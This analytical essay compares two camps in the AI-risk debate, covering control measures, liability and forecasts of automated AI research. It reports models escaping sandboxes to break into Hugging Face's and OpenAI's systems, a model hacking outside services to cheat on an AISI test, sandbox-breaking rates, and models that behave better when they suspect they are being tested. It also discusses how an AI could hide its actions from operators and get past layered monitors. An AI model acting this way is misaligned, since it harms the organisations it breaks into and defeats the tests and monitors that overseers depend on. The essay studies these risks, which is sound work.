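Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about alignment start from misuse. For example, an attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password can write a program that collects public information from social media, picks a target and asks a model for a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's code, so the model can't tell whether it is writing an advertisement or a fraud. It could judge better if it knew much more about its user, but collecting that information would create a new target for thieves. It would also violate least privilege, the security principle that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

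This example shows that an aligned model can still do harm when a person supplies the bad intention, but not that a misaligned model would be safe behind the same filters, since it could itself be looking for ways around them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that defences against misuse will also protect against misalignment, and they also list many ways to control AI systems while the systems are running.

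They see alignment and human approval of every action as opposite extremes. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the system. Approving every action takes so much time that the reviewers either become a rubber stamp or lose business to a less careful rival. There is a lot of room in between. Take a hospital that lets an AI system adjust drug doses:

- **Auditing:** Before launch and every few months afterwards, inspectors check whether the system's decisions serve their stated purpose.
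- **Monitoring:** Software alerts a doctor when the doses depart from the expected pattern.
- **Fail-safes:** If the system malfunctions, the pumps return to a preset dose. A related device, the circuit breaker, stops all changes once too many patients have received unusual doses.
- **Least privilege:** The system can read the charts on its own ward and nothing else.

Designers can also make a system's actions reversible, although that doesn't help with a drug that is already in a patient's blood.

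Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on resilience, a society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, which doesn't require predicting which failure will come. Some of the measures they favour, such as protecting the free press, have little to do with AI. Others include building expertise in government, protecting whistleblowers and giving defenders better tools. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few actors, partly because it creates single points of failure. When many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Windows in the 2000s. The AI Futures Project finds it odd to expect a more decentralized industry to respond faster to emergencies. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily in a world with a few large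 banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Alignment has a place in this scheme, though a modest one. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues founded a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), on four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
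3. Existing institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
4. Managing AI's risks takes a broad portfolio of defences. Alignment is only one part of it, and resilience, now the most neglected part, must become central.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that model alignment had a very limited role, so the fourth thesis is perhaps slightly more favourable to alignment. They still expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment. The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support if OpenAI could have prevented it with existing methods.

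### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI systems are close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the project doubts that control will keep working as systems become more capable. To explain why, it cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you from any adversary except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and that nothing will protect you from Mossad.

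In ordinary computer security, a company can assume that its spam filter isn't working against it and that most attackers won't spend a government's budget to break in. Spy agencies can't assume either. They have excellent computer security and still worry that their own staff may be working for the other side, which is their version of the alignment problem. If a superintelligence were adversarial, nobody else could safely make those assumptions either.

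The same worry applies to using several defences at once. Suppose a system must get past four safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through all four. If any attempt that beats one also beats the others, one in ten gets through. A very capable system might plan around all of them. The safeguards might also share a weakness, especially if they are AI systems that developers trained in similar ways. The AI Futures Project warns that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China use AI systems against each other, and the two systems make a deal.

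One method Narayanan and Kapoor list, using simpler and more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones, would help here. A simple supervisor is less likely to join a conspiracy, but it is also easier to fool. Whether it can do the job depends on how large the gap in ability becomes, so the risk still depends on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in control because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people working with AI. If they are wrong, restricting a system's permissions will not reliably limit what it can do.

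### Competition

Control costs money even when it would work, and a firm that hands authority to AI sooner than its rivals may gain an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners ran such races because much of the harm from accidents fell on other people. Regulators ended these races by making companies bear the cost themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They offer social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act.

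Liability deters a firm less when the possible harm exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion can gain $20 million by giving an AI system more authority, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the firm ought to wait. But it can't lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. Even if the courts work perfectly, taking the risk gains the firm $10 million on average and leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $90 million. Compulsory insurance or a licensing rule could change the decision, but only if a government imposes it before the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related danger, that a company might be big enough to take civilisation down with it, and answer that power should be less concentrated. That wouldn't fix the incentive in this example,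 which gets worse as the firm gets smaller.

There are signs that institutions are granting power too early. The 2025 essay reported no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks and called the adoption rate a key metric. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), had warned that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had by then admitted to being too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves.

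The essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a large omission. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If armed forces depend on civilian AI, governments have a reason not to restrict the companies that make it. An army that fears losing a war is also under more pressure than a hospital to trust an AI system early.

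Step 3 is therefore more convincing as advice than as a prediction. Institutions can require evidence that a system is trustworthy before they give it more power, and some do, but competition gives others a reason not to wait for it.

### The joint statement

The two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground*, through the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

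Both camps agree that alignment is unsolved for current AI systems and that research on it deserves investment. They also expect AI systems on the current path to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They therefore think alignment should not be the last or only line of defence. In their view, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Both camps oppose letting current systems autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.

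Each side made a concession. The *AI 2027* team endorsed limits on the power given to AI, which is the defence Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that evaluations can miss misalignment, so passing early trials is weaker evidence that a system is aligned.

The two camps still disagree about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both agree that the world would not be normal if such a system were built and put into use within a decade. *AI 2027* judged this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

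The two sides also disagree about what would keep people safe if strong AGI came. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as extremely important, predicting that other means of control will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. It allows for handing important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled, but describes developers as nowhere near able to provide that proof. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to keep helping. In their view, the ban on giving AI dangerous amounts of power can stay in place indefinitely, whether or not alignment is solved, provided that institutions keep to it and AI systems cannot get the power some other way.

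## Dangers that can arise before a system is widely used

The main objection to the view that risk depends on how widely a system is adopted is that a model may be dangerous while a company is still training and testing it, before anyone outside the company uses it. A model at this stage runs on powerful computers, often with software tools and some connection to other machines, so it could already do damage.

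Let C be a model's capability and A the share of society that has adopted it. The expected harm then has two parts:

harm = D(C) + U(C, A)

U is the harm from outside use, which is zero when adoption (A) is zero. D is the harm from training, testing and use inside the developer, which doesn't depend on A. Slow adoption limits U but not D, so the objection from gradual change is only as strong as the argument that D stays small.

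Danger could grow in two ways while adoption is still near zero. A model could escape its developer's control during training or testing, or the developer could use its models to automate AI research and make them much more capable.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September pause

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI gives its account of in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is the best-documented case of a model getting out of control before release. In July 2026, during internal tests of cybersecurity skills, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with weaker safeguards than the company's public products.

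According to the news site The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company didn't connect its own models to the break-in until the next day.

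eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models under evaluation got into the systems of real organisations.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. This comes close to directly denying Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise primarily from deployment. The company also extended its monitoring to training runs and tests that it had previously left out. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

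A second failure followed within weeks. An agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out what has changed:

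- Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- The company writes safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

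OpenAI also now monitors every internal use that involves tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it does so because the July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

These incidents show that the gradual view is wrong on one point. A model with no public users harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to use it. The same harm could have happened even if Hugging Face had refused to adopt any AI.

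Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI did deploy the model, in the sense that it ran the model, gave it tools and lowered its safeguards. People gave the model its power, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if "deployment" includes laboratory tests, it happens very early, often while the model is still in training. Deployment in this sense does not have to wait for managers to change their habits or for regulators to approve a device, and those delays were the reason to expect danger to arrive slowly.

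The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. As far as OpenAI could tell, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. A catastrophe would require a system to keep its access after people had noticed, and to use it to cause damage that nobody could repair. In July, people noticed and removed the agents' access. The days this took are more worrying, because a more capable system with a more harmful goal would have had the same time to act.

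Defenders of the deadline rarely mention that a model is far easier to switch off before it is adopted than after thousands of firms have built it into their work. OpenAI could halt its most capable models for eleven days because no hospital depended on them. The company could make the decision alone, and the halt mostly disrupted its own research. But outsiders see very little of what happens inside a laboratory, so they mostly have to rely on the developer to notice a problem and act on it.

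### Automating AI research inside one company

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If each model speeds up research on the next, recursive self-improvement has begun. This process needs computers, data and the developer's staff, but the only customers it needs are those who help pay for it. A company could develop several generations of models in the time a hospital takes to approve one.

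How fast this goes depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast as before. In the first row of the table, research stays at that speed. In the other rows, each year's worth of progress at the old pace makes research another 35% faster, either up to a limit of three times the old pace or without limit. The 35% and the limit are invented for illustration.

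| Research speed | Time for 5 years' worth of progress | Time for 10 years' worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1.7 times the old pace | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Grows, but stops at 3 times | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Grows without limit | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

With no limit, the times form a geometric series, and any amount of progress would take less than 2.3 years. That can't happen, so some bottleneck must eventually slow research, though people disagree about how soon.

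The figure of 1.7 comes from the AI Futures Project, which derived it from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, as they tentatively guess, it sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

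The estimated acceleration is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Much of the data came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

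In its filing to go public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, interprets the investigation's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

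### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR published. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term marks roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the most bullish forecaster had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

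METR's estimate had surprised them, because even their most aggressive forecast from the summer had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They responded by extending several trends and rerunning their main model using only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
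| Main model, restricted to futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff believe AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

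The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods aren't independent. The forecasters name METR's report on a single company as their biggest source, and if its central estimate is too high, several of the dates become later. The February date also becomes later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The forecasters published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

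The staff surveys deserve particular caution. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report from Anthropic in May, found that a survey of the company's employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues agree that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

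The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, so both could be right, but a forecast that has moved this much in a few months could move again.

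### Google DeepMind's conflicting reports

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

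In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, which is much easier to achieve than a closed loop that runs without people.

These statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace, and AI would then be a major factor in its progress without that progress accelerating. Circumstances may also have changed between the two statements. Either way, the October report is the best evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible jump in speed, and it is a reason to hesitate before treating Anthropic's figures as typical of the industry.

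### Research that is hard to check

Critics of the forecasts argue that coding gains might not speed up research because AI does better on some kinds of tasks than others. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of AI research use easily verified tasks, in which an agent tries to raise a score and a program checks whether it succeeded.

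*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 10 August 2026) reports what it calls shadow evaluations, which were run to test the other kind. It comes from the CRUX project, whose team includes Narayanan. The team took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has drifted from what it was built for. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, a budget for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would grade a conference submission.

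They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves, although most of the project's collaborators had predicted they would get stuck in errors. Their judgement was the weak point. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, dropped them after small and unconvincing experiments, and ended up with their weakest ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

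Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the result wasn't peculiar to one model. But companies have released stronger models since August, and evaluations like this go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from gradually raising well-defined scores.

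Mathematical results from late 2026 make it harder to describe the gap as one between routine and creative work. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and a computer checked the proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal model had found the central algorithm without human input. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

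Finding such a proof takes originality, and a system has to abandon many approaches along the way. But mathematics is unusual in that a checker can reject a wrong proof with little effort and near certainty. An idea for training a better model may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, which can take weeks and a great deal of money. So the proofs are strong evidence that AI can do original work when checking is easy, but weaker evidence about AI research, where checking often takes the most time and money. They still count against the view that today's models lack creativity in general.

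Better AI reviewers could also close the gap. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. The AI reviewers in the experiment rejected most drafts, but both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Bottlenecks inside a laboratory

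The critics' reply to the forecast is that a laboratory is an organisation too, with its own slow steps. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding s times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time, coding ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Kwa discusses limits of this kind in a LessWrong post on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

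Computing power is another limit. A company can copy an AI researcher thousands of times, but all the copies have to share the same chips. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour L and computing power K, so that its pace is proportional to √(L × K). Making progress 1.7 times as fast with the same K then takes 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much effective labour. That is why Lifland and colleagues regard a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress as much more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. Further gains would also take disproportionately more labour unless computing power grew too. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and human staff to slow down, which would slow progress before counting any help from automation.

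A researcher who picks better experiments needs to run fewer, so good judgement can partly substitute for computing power. This makes the CRUX result more relevant than its small size suggests, because agents that abandon good ideas after weak tests would waste scarce computing power however quickly they write code. If later models acquire that judgement, shortages of judgement and computing power would both hold back research less.

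None of these limits is fixed. The half of the time spent on other work can shrink as AI takes over more of that work, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. I give this finding more weight than the exact dates in the forecast because it comes from people who saw the company's data. But it covers only one year at one company, and a bottleneck may be hard to see until it slows research.

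### A faster kind of gradual change

If danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how widely it is used, the gradual view's original timetable no longer holds. The decades that factories took to adapt to electricity are a reasonable guide to how soon AI will change most workplaces, but a poor guide to how soon a laboratory will have a dangerous model.

A narrower version of the argument survives. Capability might rise in steps small enough for developers to test each new model, contain it, and stop when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in September. Danger would then grow gradually with capability rather than with adoption. This version depends on incidents inside laboratories staying repairable as models improve, and on people remaining a working part of the research process. Narayanan stated the second condition when he excluded a closed loop of self-improvement from his forecast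 of slow change. Google DeepMind's figure of 88% suggests that the loop there was far from closed in October.

It would also be quick. In the earlier table, even with progress limited to three times the old pace, ten years' worth takes less than four. Bottlenecks inside a laboratory could therefore prevent an explosion and still leave far less time than the critics' comparison with electrification implies. A few developers and the governments that oversee them would make the most important decisions in those years, and most of the institutions in Narayanan and Kapoor's account would have no say.

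Those institutions would still need their defences. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to switch to an openly available model running on its own machines. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience and for giving defenders good tools, even though the attack came from a model that the public had never used.

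## Whether early failures let alignment keep pace

The continuous-takeoff argument is that developers can learn from each model how to make the next one safe. It depends on capability increasing in small steps, and on developers learning enough from their mistakes soon enough. It doesn't depend on slow adoption, and could hold even if every hospital and bank in the world adopted each new model on the day of its release.

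### What counts as slow

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff, from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

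A slow takeoff can still take only a few years. If the economy doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, the takeoff would count as slow, even though the economy would have grown eightfold in seven years. Someone who became convinced only at the end of the four-year doubling would have three years left before the one-year doubling was complete.

Christiano's definition measures AI by its effect on the economy, so progress counts only when people use AI on a huge scale. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that this would happen in time. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone. He argued that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add little to output. In his view, only a system able to get around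 the bureaucracy would change that.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore requires fairly *fast* adoption. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how long institutions take to adapt, there might never be a four-year doubling, even if capability rose smoothly. The case for learning from failures would still hold without one.

### Why small steps should help

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that the classic warnings about AI relied too much on a "brain in a box", a single system that leaps far ahead of everything else in a world otherwise much like today's. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he described a different path, in which AI systems can do some tasks each year that they couldn't do the year before. Individual systems may also gradually handle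 a wider range of tasks, plan further ahead and work more independently. By the time one system can do everything a person can, many others may already be better than people at most things.

Soren's *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that some of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in the classic texts. That may be true, but Garfinkel's reasons for expecting gradual change to help don't depend on what the classic texts said.

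One of those reasons is that people are less surprised. Garfinkel compared AI with climate change, which governments are handling badly, though better than if the climate had changed overnight. Some institutions exist because people saw the change coming. For foresight to help with AI, people have to recognise where the trend leads, and those who recognise it need the power to act or influence with someone who has that power.

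Garfinkel also expected small versions of a failure to come before large ones. If AI systems tend to deceive their designers, a fairly competent system should do so, without destroying the world, before a much more competent one has the chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a case like this when it accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off an alert, and no damage followed. A small failure helps people prevent a large one only if it is visible and survivable and shares a cause with the large one.

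Supporters of the continuous view usually add that methods improve by trial and error. Garfinkel made a related point by comparing AI development to aeroplane design. Only one of the possible combinations of open and closed windows has every window closed, but aeroplanes fly that way because engineers don't pick designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible AI systems are dangerous, the ones developers build need not be, if the development process favours safe designs. That depends on the feedback developers use, however. A developer who retrains a model until it passes a test is selecting for models that pass, and some of those may have learned to recognise the test.

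The last reason is that AI of intermediate ability can help make stronger AI safe, for example by looking for past failures. After some of its models got into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those, which were too many for any human team to read. This kind of help works only if the AI is trustworthy and its mistakes are easy enough to catch. It also has to speed up safety work at least as much as capability work, which is far from certain because AI is much better at research with results that are easy to check.

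### How a smooth trend can still surprise people

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but he argued that a precursor can contain nearly all the technology and have almost none of the effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew a bit more slowly. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world.

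The natural answer is that evolution didn't select for the ability to build power stations, while AI companies want useful systems at every stage and will pay for them. Yudkowsky replied that, however evolution produced human abilities, the human case still shows that a modest change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

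Yudkowsky's argument about concealment bears more directly on learning from failures. Suppose one AI system can hide 95% of what it does from its operators, and a slightly better one can hide all of it. The first has a reason to do nothing suspicious because it would get caught, while the second can act undetected. Their abilities differ by only a few percentage points, but the operators see good behaviour until it is too late. An earlier, cruder system might avoid some behaviour its operators would object to, and Yudkowsky predicted that they would probably be delighted with it.

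The failures seen in 2026 support Garfinkel's view so far. Models misbehaved, often clumsily, when they were nowhere near able to hide their actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network, the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and some of these actions affected real people. A system waiting for its chance would not have done this. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems with long-term plans and a good sense of when somebody is watching, and these failures don't show how such a system would behave. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

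### When a model suspects a test

Testing can reveal a small failure only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. In one pre-release test, AISI found that in 96% of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI discusses the wider problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure also appears in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model faked good behaviour, because a model can wonder whether something is a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on as before.

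Anthropic's own test of the same model gave a reassuring result. Its researchers put models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which they had weakened so that a model could get out if it tried. They then measured the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, a drop of more than nine tenths within a few months.

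That could be the trial-and-error progress that the continuous view predicts. It could also mean that newer models are better at noticing when a sandbox is suspiciously easy to escape. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether training or awareness of tests explains why newer models behaved better.

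A little arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, q its rate of bad behaviour in those, and p its rate in the rest. The test then measures

m = s × q + (1 − s) × p

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios and suspects a test in 90% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves in 3% of the scenarios it thinks are real. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the bad behaviour comes from the other 10% of scenarios, and it misbehaves in 30% of those. The 3% test result is compatible with both a very safe model and a much less safe one.

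To tell these apart, researchers have to change the model's suspicion and see what happens. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model received a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs the prompt also opened with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

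| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less than the older one without the line, which looks like real progress, and 46 points less with it. A test this easy to recognize would therefore have made the improvement look twice as large. The findings come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Even the runs without the line may have looked like a test to the model, in which case the 34% is too low. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate coding task with exploitable flaws.

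Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card, the safety document released with a model, in which Anthropic describes suppressing one of the model's internal representations of being in a test. Misaligned behaviour then rose moderately. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the same model, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary work. But the model mentioned possibly being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

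For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal activity) review transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that there is no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The awareness scores don't explain the sandbox result either. Awareness rose by seven points between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, while the sandbox rate barely changed. The sandbox rate had fallen sharply earlier, after Mythos 5, but the comparison includes no awareness score for that model.

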